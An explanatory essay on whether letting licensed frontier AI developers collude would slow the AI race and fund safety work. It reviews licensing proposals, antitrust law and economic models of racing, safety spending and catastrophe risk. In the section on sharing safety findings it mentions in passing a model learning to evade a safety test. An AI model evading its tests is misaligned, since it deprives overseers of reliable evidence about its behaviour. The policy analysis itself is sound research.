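# Would collusion among licensed frontier AI developers slow the race and improve safety?

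## What collusion between licensed AI developers would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and some researchers and some of the companies' leaders believe that rivalry makes the work more dangerous than it has to be. One proposed remedy is for governments to require a license to develop frontier AI and to grant licenses only to companies that accept common safety rules. This would create a closed market with a few licensees. Companies in such markets often find it profitable to collude, which means to coordinate decisions they would otherwise make independently. Economists normally consider collusion harmful because customers pay more and get less. The harm is less clear for frontier AI, because some people want less of it and want it to arrive later.

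### The licensing setting

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a deployment licence, which a developer would need before releasing a new model widely, from a development licence, which it would need before building one. Holders of a development licence might have to protect their models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run, the long computation that produces a model. The US aviation regulator similarly approves an aircraft's design first and its manufacture separately, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses as a precedent for AI.

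Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a regime could grow out of existing reporting rules. A company planning a training run above a set amount of computation would at first only have to notify the government. Later it would have to submit a case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it would have to wait for approval. Regulators would enforce this by preventing companies that refused oversight from amassing the specialised chips that a frontier run needs. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise the national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import the chips. Belfield thinks all this may take years or decades to build, and that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies, possibly from several countries, which would be the licensees.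 The proposal for domestic rules does not address antitrust law, which prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition, so it does not settle how the licensees would behave towards one another.

### Why few licences make collusion easier

Collusion can be open or tacit. In open collusion, the companies talk and reach an agreement, and a group of independent companies that does this is called a cartel. In tacit collusion, each company holds back without any discussion because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. Either way, the companies earn more than they would by competing, and the extra profit is called the cartel rent.

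Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, use a small model to show when such restraint can last. Suppose that n companies sell the same product at the same cost. If all of them keep to a high price, they share a profit π in each period, so each earns π/n. A company that undercuts the rest slightly takes the whole of π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Keeping to the high price is worth (π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/(n(1 − δ)). That is at least as much as the one-off gain π when

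δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two companies, δ must be at least 0.50, and with three, at least 0.67. For the five to ten companies Belfield has in mind, the same formula gives 0.80 to 0.90. Each additional licence makes collusion harder to sustain because every company's share of the rent shrinks while the payoff from cheating stays the same.

Frequent contact raises δ, the value today of a dollar earned next period. If rivals notice a price cut and answer it within days, the next period is close, and a dollar earned then is worth almost a dollar now. Blocked entry also helps sustain collusion. High profits attract newcomers, and a company that expects them to compete those profits away soon has little to lose by cheating today. A licensing requirement keeps newcomers out, at least where the law applies.

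Ivaldi and colleagues also find that collusion is harder in innovative markets, and frontier AI is among the most innovative. A company that expects its next model to put it far ahead has little to fear from the rivals it leaves behind. The theory also identifies only the conditions under which companies could collude, not whether they will.

### Slower is not the same as safer

A race here means a contest in which being first is worth so much that each developer gives up safety for speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard account. Testing and security take time and money, and a company that takes the time may lose the advantages of being first, such as customers who find it hard to switch or early access to scarce chips and researchers. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but still find that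 being careful alone puts it at too great a disadvantage.

The strength of this pressure is uncertain. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Companies also have commercial reasons to make safe products, including reputation and lawsuits, though these reasons weaken when buyers cannot judge a model's safety or when the harm falls on people who never bought it. The race may end when one company reaches a decisive capability, or it may go on indefinitely. This matters for collusion because the threat of later retaliation will not deter a company that expects to have won by then.

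Collusion could slow the pace at which the leading models improve without reducing the chance of serious harm, because safety also depends on how the companies use the extra time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability is 12 months away and that the licensees do 100 units of safety work (research, testing and security) a month. They will have done 1,200 units when the capability arrives. If an agreement delays the capability to 18 months and they keep up the effort, they will have done 1,800. If they cut back to 60 units a month because they no longer fear being overtaken, the total is 1,080, which is less than with no agreement. Collusion could also reduce risk without slowing development. If the companies used their higher profits to double their monthly safety work, they would complete 2,400 units in the original 12 months.

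The value of safety work also depends on when it is done. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on making the models behave as intended. Amodei has a commercial stake in the matter, but critics of the industry can also accept this condition.

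### Four things licensees could agree on

The simplest agreement is on **prices**. The licensees might all charge the same amount per million words their models process. This would raise their profits and leave each free to train its next model as fast as before. It could even intensify the race, since winning customers from a rival is worth more when each customer is more profitable. Any gain in safety would have to come from how the companies used the extra profit.

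Of the four kinds of agreement, one on **pace** affects the speed of the race most directly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett devised. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. A pace agreement also gives each member more to gain by cheating than the other kinds do, if a secret training run could put that member in the lead.

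Licensees could also coordinate their **safety practice**, for instance by testing one another's models against a shared standard before release. The effect on safety would depend on whether they agreed on a minimum or a maximum. A shared minimum would protect careful companies from careless rivals, but the same companies could as easily agree that nobody will delay a release by more than four weeks for testing. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter", meaning that AI companies compete on it. If that is right, an agreement on safety practice can remove a company's reason to do better than the rest.

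Lastly, licensees could collude to **exclude** other companies. Those who advise the authority on its rules could jointly press for a security requirement too expensive for any newcomer to meet. Fewer companies would then race under the licensing regime, but those shut out might continue where it doesn't apply. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether such a requirement is a sincere precaution. When Amodei proposed in June 2026 that governments should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. One company's lobbying is not collusion, but there would be better grounds for the same suspicion if several licensees lobbied together.

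The question of whether collusion would help may therefore have four different answers. For example, companies could agree to slow down without becoming any safer, or agree on safety practices that reduce the risk but don't slow the race. Real cartels may also cover several matters at once, and an agreement that begins with safety can extend to prices once the companies are used to talking to each other.

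### What the law condemns and what it leaves alone

Governments object to cartels because they make buyers pay too much and leave some without the product. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Effective Action against Hard Core Cartels* (1998) defined hard core cartels as agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, restrict output or divide up markets. Its successor, OECD's *Recommendation concerning Effective Action against Hard Core Cartels* (2019), calls them the most egregious violations of competition law. Hua and Belfield note that fines in the European Union can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between rivals, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without hearing any justification.

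A joint pause in AI development could look much like a limit on output. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defectors, would also prove an agreement in court. Pleading safety may not help. When an American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on those outside the agreement.

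Purely tacit collusion, by contrast, is generally legal. The OECD puts public announcements of future prices or output in a grey zone between the two when they give rivals something to align on. Subscribers to four AI services brought a case of roughly this kind in September 2026, after the heads of the companies had publicly backed a joint slowdown. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down, but not to each company doing so on its own.

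Three other arrangements resemble collusion and need keeping apart from it:

- **A merger** puts rivals under one owner, so nobody is left to cheat. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* favours mergers or cooperation between competing AI developers as a way to slow progress, but warns that complete integration would make everything depend on a single actor. Colluding companies stay separate. Each keeps its own judgement about risk, and its own temptation to defect.
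- **A rule from the licensing authority** may demand exactly the restraint that a cartel would have chosen. The authority sets the terms, though, and the rule binds companies that would never have signed. Obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, as Felstead observes. A legislature could also authorise an agreement that the companies write themselves. That would make it lawful, but it would still be collusion.
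- **Sharing safety findings** leaves each company free to set its own prices and schedule. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists incident reports, test methods and pooled computing power among the things that rivals could usefully share, and warned in Lawfare the following year that the mere fear of enforcement can deter them. The content of the exchange decides the matter. A warning that a model has learned to evade a safety test is a finding. The start date of the next training run is the sort of fact on which a cartel runs, and unfortunately also the sort that anyone verifying a pause would need.

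### The two positions

Adam Smith complained that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller proposes letting the existing AI companies collude in this way, because he considers higher profits and less innovation a lesser evil than a race to build an uncontrollable machine. He admits that the companies might become too powerful. Supporters can add that richer companies under less pressure could afford more safety work.

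Opponents doubt that companies would use the shelter in this way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that the company calling for restraint is in the lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. On this view, sheltered companies would overcharge and neglect safety, and their profits would attract rivals from outside the agreement.

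The two sides part on six points:

- whether companies with market power innovate more slowly, or faster because they can afford more research;
- whether colluding companies restrain research and risk-taking, or only prices;
- whether the cartel rent would pay for safety work or go to shareholders and larger training runs;
- whether an agreement to slow down would survive each member's temptation to cheat;
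- whether developers outside the agreement would catch up, and how careful they would be;
- whether a regulator could impose the same restraint without giving the companies a cartel.

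## The case that collusion would slow the race and fund safety

Miller's proposal starts from the economic concept of an externality, a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy a product and that can make a market go wrong. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* builds up to AI through examples of pollution that are increasingly hard to deal with. A noisy bakery can reach an agreement with a few neighbours, for instance by giving them bread. A bakery that pollutes the air of a whole city cannot bargain with everyone, but the city's government can step in. Pollution that spreads around the world requires governments to cooperate, which is harder, and if the damage also comes much later, politicians have little reason to act now. Miller thinks the danger from superintelligent AI has all of these features, and that people also disagree about whether it is a danger at all.

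Under these conditions, people may see the danger and still add to it. A company that slows down expects a rival to overtake it, and a researcher who resigns expects the company to hire someone else. Miller argues that the race could continue even if everyone in it would give up a good deal of wealth for a real cut in risk. Collusion would ease the fear that a rival will get ahead. Supporters can add that the companies would profit from collusion, so they would have less reason to fight it than a tax or a ban.

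Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that a monopoly's smaller output can be an improvement when the product harms third parties. They also report the safety argument that a single responsible developer without rivals would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. A small number of developers is also easier to monitor.

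This argument depends heavily on the companies being "responsible". When Vipra and Korinek wrote, OpenAI was the clear market leader, and both it and Anthropic had publicly promised to put safety first. The two economists warned that the profit motive worked against such promises. They added that concentration could make matters worse, since a few companies earning monopoly profits could afford larger training runs and use their buying power to corner chips and talent. They recommended an open market with safety standards like those for public utilities.

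Their analysis assumed that the market for the best models tends towards monopoly anyway, because training is expensive and serving customers is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, the number of frontier developers will stay fairly high unless something like a licensing regime holds it down.

### Why a safety race differs from a price war

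Askell and colleagues explain why the usual objection to cooperation between rivals may not apply to cooperation on safety. A price war and a race to cut safety are both collective action problems, in which all the companies would do better with restraint but each gains by abandoning it. The price war mostly benefits the public, while the safety race can leave both the public and the companies worse off, so there is less reason to stop companies from cooperating to end it.

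Their proposal is narrower than Miller's. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, even if it competes in research and everything else. Whether it will cooperate depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same, and on what it gains or loses in each case.

In an example with two companies and invented payoffs, each company gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If the rival is careful with probability p, a company can expect 3p from being careful and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from being careless. Being careless therefore yields 1 more, however much the companies trust each other.

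Suppose the companies agree that if one gets ahead alone, it will give 1.5 to the one left behind. The payoffs of 4 and 0 become 2.5 and 1.5. The expected payoff is then 1.5 + 1.5p for care and 1 + 1.5p for carelessness, so care is the better choice at every level of trust. Sharing the winnings can therefore secure care where a promise alone could not, but antitrust authorities exist to break up this kind of arrangement.

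### How rivalry lowers safety in a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

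A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

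se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or complete safety where the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. With μ set to 1, the formula gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The enmity column matters more for collusion than the number of teams, because companies in a cartel remain separate teams and n stays the same. But if they share profits, each loses less when another wins, which amounts to a lower e. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging into joint projects. They add that friendlier teams might agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

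Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two fully hostile teams and μ raised to 2, so that skill counts for more, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has reason to drop precautions to stay ahead. A cartel could therefore increase the risk if its members compared their progress without also restricting how they responded to it.

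Adding teams does not always increase the danger either. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, having more teams makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough not to take risks. With enmity at one half and μ at 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### Speed, safety and the number of companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and doom becomes more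 likely if AGI arrives.

A small example, which is an illustration and simpler than their model, shows the mechanism. Each of n companies puts a share s of its resources into speed. It wins with probability s divided by the sum of all the shares, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability s. A safe win pays 1 and anything else pays 0. If the other companies' shares add up to T, a company expects

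s(1 − s)/(s + T).

This is highest when (1 − 2s)(s + T) = s(1 − s). If all the companies choose alike, T equals (n − 1)s, and the condition simplifies to n(1 − 2s) = 1 − s. The equilibrium is

s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

That is 33% for two companies, 40% for three and 44% for five, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. The chance of disaster equals s. A company with no rivals is certain to win, so its expected payoff is 1 − s, and if it loses nothing by delay, it goes as slowly as it likes. Several companies choosing a common s would do the same, because each would win with probability 1/n at any common speed and going faster would only add danger.

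In this example, reducing the field from five companies to three lowers the chance of disaster by about 4 percentage points. Getting the last two companies to choose their speed together lowers it by up to 33 points. The benefit comes mainly from the joint decision, which a cartel could make possible but licensing fewer companies alone could not.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the research, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

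The effect of money depends on the same number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when firms are few and raises it when they are many. Two additions to the illustration show how this can happen. Let a disaster cost every company 1, whoever causes it, and let the companies value distant gains and losses less than near ones. Each company's best choice is then

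s = (1 − V)/4,

where V is what the company expects from the race while nobody has yet won. The better its prospects, the less it gains by hurrying. With two companies V is positive, and extra resources raise it by bringing the expected gain closer. With five companies V is negative, and extra resources lower it further by bringing the expected loss closer. As resources grow from almost nothing to very large amounts, the share going into speed falls from 25% to 20% with two companies, stays at 25% with three, and rises from 25% to 29% with five. Each of the five expects to lose about 0.14 in the well-funded race. It would expect to lose 0.29 if it left the race to the others.

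Cartel rent is one source of extra resources, so this result matters for how many licences a government should issue before it tolerates collusion. More money could make the companies safer if there are few licensees, but could make the race more dangerous if there are many. The number at which the effect reverses is unknown for real companies, and Belfield's five to ten licensees could fall on either side of it.

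### What a joint choice of pace could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a joint decision might matter. Its model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all of them.

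Gan asks how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts one more month of delay. The measure is the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A hazard of 1% a month for a year, for example, adds up to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts the extra month only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

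Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much value profits lose for each month they are delayed. The first term multiplies r by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the value of getting ahead, where π is the share of the industry's value that goes to whoever wins commercial leadership and κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the total is 8.3% a month, and the second term accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that.

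Even if its members cared only about money, a cartel that set one pace to maximise their combined profit would remove both of these pressures. It would count the danger to every member's business, and one member would win the prize whatever the pace. It would accept another month of delay whenever that lowered the hazard by at least r, which is 0.25%.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
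|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs with a joint pace, at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs with a joint pace and no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The 75% is a judgement that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a joint pace lowers it to about 4%, and the public still gains from the cartel, but much less. The unlimited delay is also extreme, since the labs would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capabilities research.

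The model also provides an answer to an objection to Miller. A commenter argued that chief executives, unlike their employees, control where a company's resources go, so one who feared extinction could simply stop the work. In Gan's example, a lab that cuts its research almost to zero leads the other two to cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the joint pace achieves. An executive may therefore want a collective slowdown but see limited value in slowing down alone.

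Gan's results also help separate agreements on pace from agreements on price. In the model, if the winner takes three quarters of the industry's value rather than half, the labs race at maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. If the winner takes a quarter, the chance is 49%. High cartel prices could therefore speed up the race if they mainly made leadership more lucrative, or slow it if they guaranteed every licensee a comfortable income whatever its rank.

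In the model, agreements on safety practice reduce risk, but less than agreements on pace do. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduces the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. If the labs also set their pace jointly, the risk falls to 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so Gan expects it to reduce risk without slowing the race.

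The licensees could also pool their research. If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds they would slow to the pace a cartel would choose. Pooling would work less well in practice, because labs could hold back their best results and published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### Whether companies want to slow down together

Some heads of AI companies have described their position in terms similar to those of these models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said "I would prefer that". In September Amodei sought an American antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate their pace, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman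 backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Such statements are easy to make, but they are what one would expect if fear of rivals, rather than a wish to go faster, kept companies from slowing down.

Papers disagree on whether shared fear could slow the companies without an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that watch each other perfectly and can stop for good at any time. They never stop sooner than a monopolist would, but they do stop eventually if the danger grows large enough relative to the profit from continuing. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing, because the catastrophe enters every player's calculation in the same way and cancels out.

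A second model by the same pair suggests that collusion would be most useful when the danger of disaster is moderate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at will while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of what is safe. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and mutual racing is not. In between, both are possible, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two companies racing in this middle range might need little more than a credible conversation to stop, but antitrust law makes that conversation risky.

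### The claim about money and patience

The second argument for collusion is that cartel profits would help companies fund safety work and accept delays. A company with thin profits may struggle to pay for testing and security that customers do not notice, and its investors may not tolerate a long delay. A company with high, dependable profits could pay for that work and withstand the delay, and it might also act carefully to avoid losing the licence that produces those profits. Dziuda and her co-authors offer some support, since they favour combining fewer competitors with financial help so that firms can pursue safety as well as new capabilities. But their result describes what firms would choose under the model's assumptions, and Vipra and Korinek's warning applies here too, because the same money can buy a larger training run. The claim that protected profits would improve safety needs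 to be tested against the behaviour of real companies.

### Where the models may not fit

Much of the modelling compares many developers with few. That comparison supports issuing fewer licences, which a government can do while still forbidding collusion. Collusion adds a further benefit only if the licensees choose their pace together or share their winnings, and even then they remain separate firms, each of which may be tempted to defect. In the two-company illustration, if both companies agree to put 5% of their resources into speed, each has an expected payoff of 0.475. A company that secretly put in 18% instead would have an expected payoff of 0.64.

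Real companies also differ more than the ones in the models. Gan compares identical labs that all move at the same pace, which preserves any existing lead. A company in third place may see little benefit in that. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the restraint that the two firms can sustain is for the leader to pause while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. If licensees behaved like this, an agreement would slow the leader long before it slowed the whole industry, and the leader would have to give up its advantage.

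The models may also exaggerate the conflict between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the two compete for the same scarce resources. But in Gan's baseline, labs use 45% of their computing power to serve customers and only 5% for safety research, so they could increase safety research several times over by giving up revenue, without taking anything from capabilities. Some safety work also makes a model more reliable and easier to sell, and Askell and colleagues accept that it may speed development somewhat. The more safety and speed overlap, the weaker the case for suppressing competition to protect safety. Askell and colleagues also note that drug companies value speed without a general collapse in product safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive.

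Finally, the simplest models leave out the losses from delay, which give even a lone company a reason to hurry. In the illustration, suppose a lone company that puts a share s of its resources into speed reaches AGI in 1/s years, and the prize loses about 5% of its value with each year of waiting. The company's best choice is then to put 20% of its resources into speed and finish in five years. If the prize lost about 17% a year, the company would choose 33%, the same share as two rivals who lose nothing by waiting. A cartel of impatient companies might therefore slow down very little.

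Waiting can itself be dangerous. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping a strong one in use, which continues during a pause. If the companies learn nothing about safety in the meantime, slowing down only prolongs that second danger, and in Gan's calibration neither racing labs nor a cartel would choose to slow down. The joint pace in the model reduces risk because the model assumes that safety research continues at full strength throughout the delay. A real cartel would have to be willing to fund that research.

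The public's interests also differ from the cartel's. The labs in Gan's model weigh a catastrophe only by the profits it would destroy, ignoring the harm to everyone else and the benefits that customers lose by waiting. Taking the harm into account would justify more delay than the cartel chooses, while taking the lost benefits into account would justify less. Lengthening the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 would also give outsiders more than four extra years to catch up.

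## The case that sheltered companies neglect safety and exploit their position

Opponents of collusion doubt that sheltered companies would keep up the safety research on which the joint slowdown in Gan's model depends. In their view, companies do safety work partly to compete for customers, staff and regulators' trust, and would lose that reason if they stopped competing. Managers without rivals also tend to work less hard. And the owners may keep the extra profits from the cartel, or spend them on defending their market position.

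### Competing to be the safe choice

Amodei wants companies to slow down together, but he also gives one of the clearest accounts of how rivalry can make them safer. He calls this a race to the top and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes how it works in hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

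Collusion could remove that pressure. If all the licensees agree to follow the same safety practice, a recruit who cares about safety has no reason to prefer one over another. German carmakers, for example, once agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. Licensees could also agree not to hire one another's staff. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) recalls that the biggest technology companies had a secret pact of this kind covering their top engineers. An agreement on price alone would do less damage and might even help, since companies that cannot undercut one another have to attract customers in other ways.

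Regulators also benefit from differences between companies. A regulator that oversees five developers can ask why four of them test less than the fifth. If all five agree on a common practice, the regulator has nothing to compare it with, and each company can describe it as the best the industry can manage.

The evidence for a race to the top comes largely from Amodei. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic led the others to improve, because all of them faced the same regulatory pressure. If that pressure explains the similarity, collusion would reduce safety less than its opponents fear. Amodei also concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that the leading company has the most influence on rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

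Customers are also a doubtful source of pressure for safety. Doctorow argues that switching from one chatbot to another costs almost nothing, and makers of AI gadgets told him they could change supplier with a click. A company whose model leaked its clients' files could therefore lose their business quickly. But in Doctorow's example, OpenAI's best customers left for Anthropic after a major update to Anthropic's model, Claude. Customers who can switch that easily also reward whichever company releases the next strong model first.

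The bigger difficulty is that buyers cannot see or price the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can spend $100 million to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected benefit is $10 billion, or about $1.25 per person. Customers receive that benefit whether or not they buy from the careful company, so even a fully informed customer has no selfish reason to pay that company more.

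Staff and regulators are in a better position than customers to reward this kind of care, because they know more about what happens inside the companies and some of them worry about harm to strangers. Opponents of collusion therefore have a stronger case against agreements on hiring or safety practice than against agreements on price.

### Tsoy's model of everyday errors

Buyers do notice ordinary failures, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how competition affects safety for failures of this kind. In the paper's setup, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such errors rarer by paying for more safety training.

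The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, n, and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm next decides how much training to add, k, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale, including the cost of errors, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the weight of errors, and β is how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit a firm's task less well than the firm's own data. The safety level the customer experiences is k + n^ρ.

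Each firm adds training until another unit costs as much as it saves. If a unit costs λ, and A is the rate at which the firm's profit falls when its cost per sale rises, the safety level is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

unless the provider has already gone further. Competition affects A. A firm with fewer errors has lower costs, so it sells more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain. For the industry as a whole they are only a transfer, so firms that maximised their joint profit would ignore them and use a smaller number in place of A. With m firms, the ratio of A to that smaller number is

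(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. The ratio is above 1 whenever the services compete at all. Firms acting alone therefore invest more in safety than would suit them as a group.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas with γ = 0.5 and β = 1. It covers cases in which the firms add their own training, and sets the safety level of two competing firms at 100.

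| Number of firms | Each decides alone | Joint profit maximised | Profit and customers' benefit maximised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 3 | 93 | 72 | 102 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |

Coordination lowers safety in every row, and the loss grows with the number of firms. In the second column, the firms still compete for sales and coordinate only their safety spending, as licensees might under an agreement on safety practice. The last column leaves out the harm that errors do to customers, so the best safety level for the public may be higher than shown.

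Adding competitors also lowers safety in this example, because each firm sells less and gains less from any improvement. Two competing firms are safer than five, and safer than any group that maximises its joint profit. A government guided only by this model would issue few licences and forbid the licensees to collude.

A frontier developer is more like the provider than the travel agencies, though, and competition among the firms does not ensure that the provider does enough safety training. The provider pays the whole cost of this training but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and has data with ρ at 0.5, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains with it separately.

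In Tsoy's model, a provider with more bargaining power keeps more of the benefit and invests more in safety. This is some support for collusion, since licensees that colluded on price would presumably have more bargaining power over their customers. But the main model has only one provider, so it cannot show how much safety would be lost if several frontier developers stopped competing.

Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. The result depends on this restriction, because a travel agency works to prevent bad advice when it bears the losses, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer. The model supports the claim that collusion would make AI products less reliable, but it does not settle whether collusion would raise or lower the catastrophic risk that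 leads people to propose it.

### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A company sheltered from fierce competition can make money without constantly improving, so its managers may put off difficult decisions and tolerate poor work. In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein called the waste that builds up when nothing presses an organisation to do its best "X-inefficiency". He argued that this waste could cost an economy more than the high prices that economists usually blame on monopoly.

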